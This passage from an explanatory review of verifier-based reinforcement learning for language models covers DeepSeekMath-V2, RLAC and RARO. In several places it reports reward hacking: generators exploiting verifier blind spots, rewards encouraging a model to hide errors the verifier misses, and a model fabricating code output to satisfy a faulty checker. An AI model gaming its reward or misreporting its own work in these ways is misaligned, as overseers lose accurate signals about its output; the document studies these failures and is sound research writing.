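Like Tango, an earlier method called PRIME updates its verifier alongside the generator, but PRIME's verifier learns from labelled solutions and outputs scores without written reasoning. With the same starting model and training data, PRIME averaged 44.8% on the maths benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for Tango after 300 steps. Since both methods use co-training, the difference is evidence for Tango's kind of verifier rather than for co-training.

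### A frozen verifier that gives feedback

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a verifier first and then froze it while the generator learned. A model can often find a mistake by comparing a solution with a correct one, even if it would otherwise miss it, and they used this to train the verifier. They gave the same model the generator's attempt both with and without a reference solution, and trained it to make its feedback without the reference more like its feedback with it. A further reward encouraged correct verdicts.

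The generator then trained with the frozen verifier. The generator wrote a solution, and the verifier either accepted it or explained what seemed wrong so that the generator could revise it, for several rounds if necessary. The reward depended only on whether the last answer matched the answer key.

The generator, based on Qwen3-8B, had already stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. Wu and Raghunathan tested it on hard problems, which the original Qwen3-8B had solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, and on the hardest problems, which it had never solved in 32 attempts. Training with the frozen verifier raised the generator's first-attempt accuracy, measured without the verifier's help, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same amount of additional RLVR produced no improvement.

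So a generator can learn a great deal while its verifier stays fixed. Unlike the fixed verifier in Tango's letter task, this one had already learned from the generator's mistakes. Its judgements also did not affect the reward. A misleading comment could lead to an unhelpful revision, but the generator could not increase its reward by getting the verifier to accept a wrong answer. In Tango, the verifier's step judgements are part of the reward, so its errors can directly reinforce bad steps.

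The separately trained verifier contributed only part of the gain. Averaged over the two sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the generator gave feedback on its own solutions, so most of the improvement seems to come from practising revision. This does not show that an unchanging verifier is enough, because the generator's feedback on its own work could change as it learned. The gap was larger with 20 rounds of revision at test time, when accuracy was 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% with self-feedback.

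Another of their experiments is relevant to how Tango trains its verifier. They used the original Qwen3-8B as a fixed generator and compared several ways of training a verifier to guide its revisions. Rewarding only correct verdicts, as Tango does apart from a reward for layout, helped only marginally, whereas learning from reference solutions as much as doubled final accuracy. A correct verdict can mark an answer as wrong without showing the generator what to change. When they supplied perfect verdicts from the answer key, adding an untrained verifier's comments raised accuracy on the hard problems by 5.2 points, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2.

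The two papers are compatible because Tango uses its verifier's judgements to reward steps, not to guide revisions. Together they suggest that training both models at once matters most when the verifier supplies the reward, since the generator then learns to produce outputs that the verifier misjudges. A direct test would compare Tango with a version whose verifier was trained to the same skill beforehand and then held fixed. Wu and Raghunathan propose a compromise, training the next verifier on the improved generator's attempts, but they ran only one round of generator training.

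Both methods also take their ground truth from problems with known answers. Wu and Raghunathan raised accuracy on the hardest questions in a science benchmark from 1.5% to 21.0% by adding revision with their trained verifier, but those questions also have known answers, and the researchers list open-ended reasoning as an unresolved problem. The winter advice has no known answer against which Tango could check a verdict, and no reference solution that would show what the verifier had missed.

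## DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier for proofs that have no answer key

A proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers has no final answer for a program to check, because everyone already knows the statement is true. A verifier has to judge the argument itself, and two correct arguments may look completely different. In this respect a proof resembles the winter advice. But mathematicians broadly share a standard of rigour, and whether a proof meets it depends on nothing outside mathematics, so the verifier doesn't have to predict customers or weather.

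In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a verifier for proofs that have no answer key, and used its scores to train a generator. They wanted an alternative to rewarding right answers partly because a model can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. They also report that models trained with that reward often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

### Learning to score proofs

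The researchers collected 17,503 problems from contests listed on Art of Problem Solving, a maths education website, favouring olympiad problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or missing details
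- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis of any faults and then gives its own score. If the analysis has the required layout, the reward is:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If the expert scored a proof 0, the verifier gets a reward of 1 for scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and 0 for scoring it 1.

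This formula leaves out the analysis. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the expert scores it 0. The verifier could overlook the division, object to a correct step elsewhere, score the proof 0 and receive the full reward. RL Tango's verifier also reached a correct verdict for a wrong reason when it confused n with log n. A generator that revised its proof using such an analysis would rewrite the correct step and leave the division unchanged.

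### Checking the faults that the verifier names

To stop the verifier from reporting faults that don't exist, Shao and colleagues added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts scored some of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to match those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether each fault reported in an analysis exists and whether the faults justify the score the verifier gave the proof. An analysis gets 0 if none of the faults it reports are real, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real and its wording and the proof's score are also right.

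The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. In the example above, the verifier would now earn 1 × 0 = 0.

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The verifier had been trained to raise this quality score, so some of the increase could reflect learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Scores from experts would have been stronger evidence that the analyses improved.

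Meta-verification does not catch faults that the verifier misses. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. A missed fault lowers the verifier's reward only through the score for the proof, and only if someone has scored that proof correctly.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

At first, the generator's reward was simply the verifier's score for its proof. But when the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

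reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is 1 minus the difference between the score the generator claims and the score the verifier gives, multiplied by a meta-verification score for the generator's analysis. If that analysis gets full marks, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 0 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 1 |
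|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The generator earns a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it assesses the proof honestly, and nothing if it falsely claims success. For a half-right proof, it earns 0.62 if it is honest and at most 0.50 if it overclaims. A half-right proof with a useless self-assessment still earns 0.38, more than a worthless proof assessed honestly, so honesty cannot make up for bad work. The generator earns the most by finding and repairing faults in its proof before it finishes.

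The self-assessment also provides a training signal on problems the generator cannot solve. Suppose the generator writes four worthless proofs, and its self-assessments rate only one of them as worthless. The rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO turns them into the same advantages as when one of four replies solved the candle question.

"Honest" here means agreeing with the verifier. If the generator finds a fatal error that the verifier misses, it earns 0.76 for reporting the error and 1.00 for claiming the proof is perfect. The reward therefore encourages the generator not to report errors that the verifier misses.

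In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model with a reward largely copied from DeepSeekMath-V2, but gave self-assessment zero weight. Their full system reached the gold-medal standard at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It combined three versions of the model and used two of them to check proofs, so it depended less on a generator's assessment of its own work.

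### Labelling new proofs by repeated checks

DeepSeek trained its verifier and generator in turns, whereas RL Tango updates both throughout training. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier, then trained a generator that started as a copy of it. The next round's verifier started from a model that combined the skills of both.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new examples with correct scores. Experts took longer to score these proofs too. The researchers first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses as a guide, and then automated the whole process:

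1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault several times, and the analysis stands if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score stand, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported fault stands, the proof receives a score of 1.
5. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

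This procedure replaced all human annotation in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, though they give no figure.

The procedure lets a few confirmed objections outweigh many analyses that found no flaw. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this choice in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Taking a majority vote among repeated checks barely changed accuracy, but rejecting a proof if any check found a flaw raised accuracy steadily as the number of checks grew. If most checks miss a subtle flaw, a majority vote will miss it too. Strong and weak models accepted correct proofs at similar rates and differed mainly in how many flawed proofs they caught.

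Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini, it raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 68% to 84% but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%.

Repeated checking works well when each check has some chance of finding the flaw. If that chance is 10% and the checks are independent, the probability that 64 checks all miss the flaw is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the model cannot recognise a kind of flaw, all 64 checks will miss it. The procedure would then score the flawed proof 1, and the next verifier would learn from that label to accept similar proofs. The generator would then get full marks for writing them. In RL Tango, an answer key at least exposes flaws that lead to a wrong answer, but once experts stop scoring proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2, nothing outside the models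 would reveal the mistake.

### Evidence of shared blind spots

The Nemotron system's result at the 2026 IMO suggests that such blind spots exist. When the contest ended, the system's own checks gave it about 32 points out of 42. In a later analysis, a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave it about the same score. The official graders gave it 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The whole difference came from two problems, for each of which the graders gave one point and the models gave more. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a "shared blind spot" in checking by models.

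They also examined 25 proofs that the system had accepted on practice problems. One relied on an invalid claim of symmetry, and a counterexample disproved its answer. Each of the three versions of Nemotron had checked this proof eight times and given it full marks every time.

Using different versions of the model did catch some errors. On a set of difficult proofs, one version accepted 4.5% of the flawed ones when all eight of its checks had to agree. Requiring eight checks from a second version to agree as well reduced this to 1.1%, but it also raised the share of correct proofs rejected from 69% to 81%. The jury of models determined which proofs counted as flawed, so these figures leave out any error that the jury also missed.

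Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models to mark every step of 200 proofs. On average, each model marked between 72% and 80% of the proofs entirely correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect all four to go wrong on fewer than one proof, but all four went wrong on 26. Some of these cases depend on marking conventions, such as whether the last step of an unfinished proof counts as an error. Some proofs are also harder than others.

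Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information is lost when judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The task was much simpler than judging a proof, so the exact figures may not apply to proofs.

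Human labels have errors too. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had marked as correct and GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained critical errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and only two of GPT-5's objections were wrong. Of 20 such objections from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 were wrong. Automatic labelling can therefore be more reliable than human scoring if the verifier is strong or something filters out its false objections.

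### Contest results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used one model to write, check and revise proofs. The model first wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times, producing 4,096 analyses per problem. It then used these analyses to revise the highest-scoring proofs, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
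|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Mathematical experts, not the contests' official graders, marked the proofs for DeepSeek, so the comparison with human contestants is less exact, but the marking was still a check from outside the model. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

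Some of the other results depend on DeepSeek's own verifier, which scored DeepSeekMath-V2 above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems written for the test. DeepSeek had trained the generator to earn high scores from earlier versions of this verifier, which may have given DeepSeekMath-V2 an advantage.

DeepSeekMath-V2's contest results show that a generator can become very good at proofs when its reward comes from a trained verifier. Nemotron's official result supports the same conclusion, since its training used a similar reward. Shao and colleagues did not compare DeepSeekMath-V2 with a system whose verifier stayed fixed, so their results do not show how much the repeated rounds of co-training contributed.

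### Formal proof as a source of ground truth

One way to avoid a shared blind spot is to take labels from a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write each step of a proof in both prose and Lean, without seeing Lean's response. If Lean rejected a step, a second model classified the error as one in the mathematics or only in the code. The researchers then labeled the prose steps before the first mathematical error as correct and the rest as incorrect.

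The researchers used these labels to train a verifier that reads only prose. A 4-billion-parameter model marked 48.2% of their 200 test proofs entirely correctly before this training and 74.7% after it. Training on human labels for the steps of shorter maths solutions raised the share to only 60.3%. A copy trained to solve problems got much better at solving them but no better at checking proofs (48.3%).

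The trained verifier did much worse at choosing among 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, picking a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The labels were also imperfect. When another model audited 60 steps that the method had labelled as containing one of the two most common mathematical errors, it rated 26 of them as sound. Lean checks the code exactly, but a model still has to interpret the result to label the prose.

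Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and several proof checkers confirmed it. Its correctness therefore does not depend on a trained verifier's judgement. A verifier like DeepSeekMath-V2's remains useful for the many proofs that exist only in prose.

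### A strong verifier without a world model

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier judges proofs that have no answer key, and it uses no simulator and forecasts no events. This is a counterexample to the claim that every verifier of work without an answer key needs a world model. It does not contradict the weak claim, which does not cover proofs because their validity does not depend on later events.

The verifier does have to learn how mathematicians grade proofs, since people can disagree about how much detail a proof may leave out. On a benchmark that excuses a missing justification if the solution is still valid, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' verifier did worse than the one trained on human labels. They suspect the difference in grading conventions explains most of the gap. In a loose sense, then, a proof verifier predicts what an expert would accept. But experts can write down most of that standard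 and apply it to the proof itself, so the verifier doesn't need to model anything that happens after the proof is written.

Meta-verification also relies on the evidence being in the text. If a verifier objected that the report on candle prices had multiplied 134 by £3 incorrectly, a meta-verifier could confirm this by repeating the multiplication. If the verifier objected that a 10% price cut would not raise sales by a third, the meta-verifier would need to know as much about the customers as the verifier did. Agreement among 64 checks on this objection would show only that the model's judgments about the customers were consistent.

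## RLAC: a critic that looks for one mistake, and an outside check

In DeepSeekMath-V2, a model decides whether a fault that another model reports is real. RLAC (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic) leaves that decision to a validator outside the models. The critic names one likely fault in an output, and the validator checks it by consulting Wikipedia for a biography or running the code for a program. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University released the method in November 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

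### Too many criteria to check

A biography is fully correct only if every fact in it is true. The eight-sentence biographies in *RLAC* average about 30 facts each. FactScore, a common measure of their accuracy, uses a language model to split a text into separate facts, checks each one against Wikipedia and gives the share that are correct. If a generator writes ten biographies for each of 120 people, verifying every fact takes about 36,000 checks in a single round of training.

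Splitting a text into facts can also make a verifier count one mistake several times. If a sentence calls Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor, a model might extract the claims that he is a singer, a Hong Kong singer and a renowned Hong Kong singer. All three would be false if "singer" were wrong.

A program has to meet an endless list of criteria. A function that resizes a drawing, for example, has to work for every drawing and every size. Using a reward model avoids the work of running all these checks but makes reward hacking more likely.

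### From every criterion to the worst one

Let R(x, y, c) be 1 if the output y meets criterion c for the request x, and 0 if it does not. RLAC starts from the fact that multiplying these values together gives the same result as taking the smallest:

R(x, y, c₁) × R(x, y, c₂) × … = min over c of R(x, y, c)

Both sides are 1 if the output meets every criterion and 0 if it fails even one. A verifier that could go straight to a failed criterion would therefore need only one check. RLAC trains a critic to find that criterion, which turns training into a game between two models:

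max over generators, min over critics: E[R(x, y, c)]

The critic chooses c after reading the request and the output, and E is the average over requests, outputs and the critic's choices. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. If the critic never misses a fault, the generator can raise its average reward only by writing fully correct outputs more often. A weaker critic misses some faults, so the generator can also be rewarded for flawed outputs.

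Suppose a biography contains ten facts and one is false. Checking all ten will find the false one, but takes ten calls to the validator. Checking one at random takes a single call, but finds it only 10% of the time. If a critic can pick out the false fact 60% of the time, a single call achieves what would take six calls with random checking.

The critic also gives the generator a stronger signal. With a reliable validator, a flawless biography always earns 1. The flawed biography earns 0.9 on average under random checking, so training hardly distinguishes between the two. With the critic, the flawed biography earns only 0.4.

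### How the two models learn

For biographies, each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of each person.
2. The critic makes four proposals for each biography. Each one names a sentence and states the false claim in at most eight words.
3. The validator checks that the claim really appears in that sentence, and then checks it against Wikipedia.
4. Both models update on the results.

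The first check in step 3 stops the critic from earning a reward by inventing a false claim that isn't in the biography. With four proposals instead of one, a critic with a 60% success rate per proposal would find the false fact 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴) if the proposals were independent, but a real critic may repeat the same wrong guess.

The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), an algorithm that learns from pairs of outputs. For the generator, each pair consists of a biography that passed, y⁺, and one about the same person that failed, y⁻:

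loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model gives a biography, p₀ is the same probability for a reference copy of the model, β is a scaling factor, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for the passing biography grows stronger than the reference copy's. The critic learns in the same way from pairs of confirmed and rejected proposals. As with GRPO, the generator learns nothing from a group of outputs that all pass or all fail.

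The critic's objections to a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud show what it learned. Before training, it disputed that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it picked out a claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, and explained that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

### Results on biographies

The researchers trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, and with ArmoRM, a reward model. The results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B were:

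| Training | Correct facts | False facts | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC's biographies contained fewer false facts than FactTune-FS's, but also slightly fewer correct ones. The researchers repeated the comparison three times with the smaller Qwen3-4B. RLAC's accuracy averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS's 0.793, each with a standard deviation of about 0.017, so RLAC's advantage is probably real but small.

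The reduction in validator calls is much larger, at 5.7 times fewer for eight-sentence biographies and 4.4 times fewer for four-sentence ones. However, this count leaves out the compute used by the critic, a model as large as the generator. FactScore also fell at first under RLAC, from 0.653 to 0.641, because the untrained critic often objected to minor points or correct facts.

FactScore's fact checker was also RLAC's validator, so any systematic error in it would affect both the training and the test. On descriptions of common medical conditions, RLAC again scored slightly higher than FactTune-FS (0.955 against 0.945), with 6.8 times fewer calls.

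Another way to avoid checking facts one by one, without training a critic, is to check the whole answer at once. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare each answer with passages from web pages, and gave a reward of 1 only if the model found no contradiction. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a method that rewarded the share of correct claims. The check takes one call to the language model per answer, but it misses false claims that the retrieved passages don't contradict.

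### Results on programs

For code, the critic writes a test input, and the validator runs the generator's program and a reference solution on it. If the outputs differ, the critic wins. The training problems came without reference solutions, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write them and kept those that passed the dataset's own tests.

In one problem, a function had to resize a drawing and fill any new area with empty pixels. The generator's program returned a blank canvas of the new size and lost the drawing. The untrained critic proposed resizing an empty canvas, which could not reveal the mistake. The trained critic proposed enlarging a canvas that was completely filled in.

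The researchers compared RLAC with AceCoder-Rule, which rewards programs for passing a prepared set of tests, and AceCoder-RM, which uses a reward model. The average scores across five sets of benchmarks were:

| Starting model | No further training | AceCoder-RM | AceCoder-Rule | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 50.8 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

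RLAC led AceCoder-Rule by less than one point with both models, but it used only 2,000 problems, about 9% of the data, and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. Tests take little compute to run, so this reduction matters less here than for biographies. The critic's main advantage is that it can write a test for each program it checks, whereas a prepared test suite has gaps that stay the same throughout training.

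### Whether the critic has to keep learning

The researchers also froze the critic and trained only the generator. On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. The frozen critic was probably missing errors that it could have learned to find. Better programs could also lower the share, but the trained critic's share stayed above 39% even though its generator ended up better. Freezing the critic had only a small effect on the generator. Its score on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, was 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems.

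On biographies, using Qwen3-4B, the results were less clear:

| Training | Correct facts | False facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| RLAC with a frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| RLAC with a trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The difference in FactScore is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The trained critic led to biographies with about four more correct facts and one more false one than the frozen critic did. The researchers attribute the frozen critic's higher score to the generator writing fewer facts, not to a real improvement in accuracy. This criticism is fair if readers want detail, but RLAC's objective rewards only the absence of mistakes, and by that standard the frozen critic's biographies may well be better because they contain fewer false facts.

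A validator that checks only whether claims are true gives no credit for saying more, or for answering the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a generator could exploit both gaps. In an early experiment, they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and continued with many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore used a reward with three parts:

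reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of correct claims, T is the total number of claims, and λ and μ weight detail and overall quality. With this reward, the share of false claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, and answers contained 23% more correct claims. However, the overall quality term again relies on a judge whose preferences have no outside check.

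### Where the knowledge of the world sits

RLAC's validator looks up existing records of a person's life, or runs a program and checks the result. This access to the world replaces a world model, so none of RLAC's models has to forecast what will happen after someone uses the output.

The critic still needs some knowledge to predict where a fault is likely to be, but a false alarm does little harm because the validator rejects it and the generator keeps its reward. If the critic misses a fault, however, the generator is rewarded for a flawed output.

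If the critic flagged the sales forecast in the report on candle prices, the validator would need either a trial in the shop or a model of the customers. At one week per trial, checking four proposals on each of ten reports would take 40 weeks, for one round of training on one question. RLAC reduces the number of checks, but each check still has to be quick and use few resources.

### When the validator is wrong

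When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with random rulings in place of the validator's, its FactScore fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.607. Real validators make fewer errors than a random one, but their errors often follow a pattern, which can be more harmful.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such patterns by adding errors to an exact checker for sums. Random errors mostly slowed learning, and so did rejecting correct answers written in a particular format. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50, and the model stopped improving. The most damaging rule accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write code and make up the code's output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

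Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and similarly concluded that whether the generator can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first.

Training can teach RLAC's critic to find mistakes it used to miss, since the critic is rewarded for finding new ones, but it cannot correct errors in the validator. If the reference program for the resizing problem also lost the drawing, both programs would give the same output, and the critic would get no reward for a test that triggered the mistake. The researchers checked whether their results depended on using reference solutions from a model related to the generator. When they used solutions from GPT-4o instead, the average score was 56.5 rather than 56.6.

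### When there is no validator

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) adapted RLAC to tasks where neither Wikipedia nor a program could settle a dispute. The tasks were to infer people's intentions from a video (IntentQA), judge a speaker's sentiment (MOSEI), recognise humour (UR-FUNNY) and follow a user's preferences (PrefEval). The validator was a frozen copy of the original model, Qwen3.5-9B. It received the recording or conversation and the disputed claim, but not the rest of the generator's answer.

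They compared this version with using the frozen model as an ordinary judge and with their own method, RLCE. In RLCE, the model writes tests that would favour one answer over another, such as whether a speaker's tone contradicts the words "nice job". The frozen copy then checks each test against the evidence. The changes from the original model's score, in points, were:

| Reward | IntentQA | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | PrefEval |
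|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model as judge | +2.08 | +2.49 | −2.67 | +2.01 |
| RLAC with a frozen model as validator | +1.50 | +2.29 | −1.15 | +10.55 |
| RLCE | +3.23 | +6.07 | +6.35 | +30.66 |

RLAC's critic helped substantially only on PrefEval, where the evidence is often explicit in the conversation. To limit computation, Ong and colleagues trained the critic on 600 examples per round instead of 4,608, which may have made it less effective. RLCE's larger gains show that a model's own judgements can support a useful reward if it compares answers using specific evidence. But Ong and colleagues could measure these gains only because the benchmarks had human labels, and they warn that such training can entrench the model's existing beliefs instead of correcting them.

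That risk grows with longer training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a model was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48, while the reward kept rising. A limited outside check can prevent much of the damage. In another study, the most common answer earned a reward only if the proof checker Lean confirmed it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when it trained on the true answers. Nothing like Lean exists for the winter advice, but a critic could learn from examples of experienced shopkeepers' advice instead of a validator's rulings.

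## RARO: a critic that learns from expert examples

Collecting good advice from experienced shopkeepers is easier than writing a rule for grading it. A critic can learn from such examples by trying to tell the experts' answers from the generator's, while the generator learns to make its answers harder to distinguish from the experts'. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) turned this idea into a method called RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization). The researchers, from Together AI and MIT, released it in November 2025 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Unlike RLAC, RARO has no validator to settle disputes.

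### Adversarial training before RARO

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs). One network produces examples, such as images, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The first network learns to fool the discriminator. Two years later Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon applied the idea to behaviour in a method called generative adversarial imitation learning. An agent learns to act so that a discriminator cannot tell its behaviour from an expert's, and nobody has to design a reward by hand.

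This kind of training was often unstable. The discriminator keeps changing, so the generator's objective keeps changing too. The generator can also cycle through a few ways of fooling the discriminator, returning to an old one once the discriminator no longer detects it. A powerful discriminator may rely on accidental details of the latest outputs. Text added another difficulty. Choosing a word is a discrete step, so the discriminator's score cannot pass back through it to adjust the generator directly. Researchers avoided this problem by using reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished text.

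### How RARO works

In RARO, one language model plays both the generator and the critic, using different prompts. Each training step has five parts:

1. As the generator, the model reasons about each question and writes several answers.
2. As the critic, it receives the question, an expert's answer and one of the generator's answers, without labels. It reasons about them and then picks one or calls a tie.
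3. The generator earns a reward from each verdict.
4. The critic judges another set of pairs, half of them new and half from earlier in training, and earns its own rewards.
5. GRPO updates the shared parameters using both sets of rewards.

The rewards are:

critic's reward = 1 for picking the expert's answer, t_c for a tie, 0 for picking the generator's

generator's reward = 1 if the critic picks the generator's answer, t_g for a tie, 0 if it picks the expert's

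For the maths tasks, Cai and colleagues set t_c to 0.55 and t_g to 0.6. The critic should therefore call a tie only when it is less than 55% confident in its choice. At 80% confidence, for example, its expected reward is 0.8 for picking an answer and 0.55 for calling a tie.

The critic's prompt asks which answer is better or correct, but its reward depends only on which one the expert wrote.

### Why the critic compares two answers

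A simpler critic would look at one answer and say whether it came from an expert or the generator. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a formula from the original work on GANs for the best possible critic of this kind:

D = e / (e + g)

D is the probability the critic should give to "expert", e is how likely an expert is to give that answer, and g is how likely the generator is to give it. Once the generator writes exactly like the experts, e equals g for every answer, so D is always 0.5 and the critic can do no better than guess at random.

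Suppose four equally good answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 from such coin tosses. RARO's version of GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. Training would strengthen two answers and weaken the other two, even though all four are equally good. If the critic instead compares each answer with the expert's and calls a tie, all four receive 0.6 and every advantage is zero, so a generator that has matched the experts can remain unchanged. The expert's answer also gives the critic a reference when the differences are small.

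Cai and colleagues removed one part of RARO at a time and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a large set of maths problems:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for generator and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason before its verdict | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of nearly two points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The training runs give clearer evidence. Without reasoning, the critic called every pair a tie and the generator stopped learning. The replay buffer stores all past answers and supplies half of the critic's pairs from them, so the critic keeps training on tricks it has already seen. Without the buffer, the critic's reward swung sharply after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually defaulted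 to ties. In the full system, the critic settled at calling about 70% of pairs ties.

Sharing one model saves memory. Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than an RLVR step, and RARO also needed more steps.

A critic that sees one answer at a time can work under other conditions. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a separate critic and used D itself as the generator's reward. When the generator nearly matches the expert, an answer earns about 0.5 instead of a random 1 or 0. They also skipped updates to the critic when it was becoming too accurate for the generator to learn from.

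The generator did much better with a larger critic. On Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle set inside a small Python program, it reached 71.8% with a critic of 1.7 billion parameters and 87.8% with one of 32 billion. RLVR reached 85.8%, but with less training. Comparing pairs may therefore be one of several remedies, and may help most when the critic is no larger than the generator.

### Results on maths and poems

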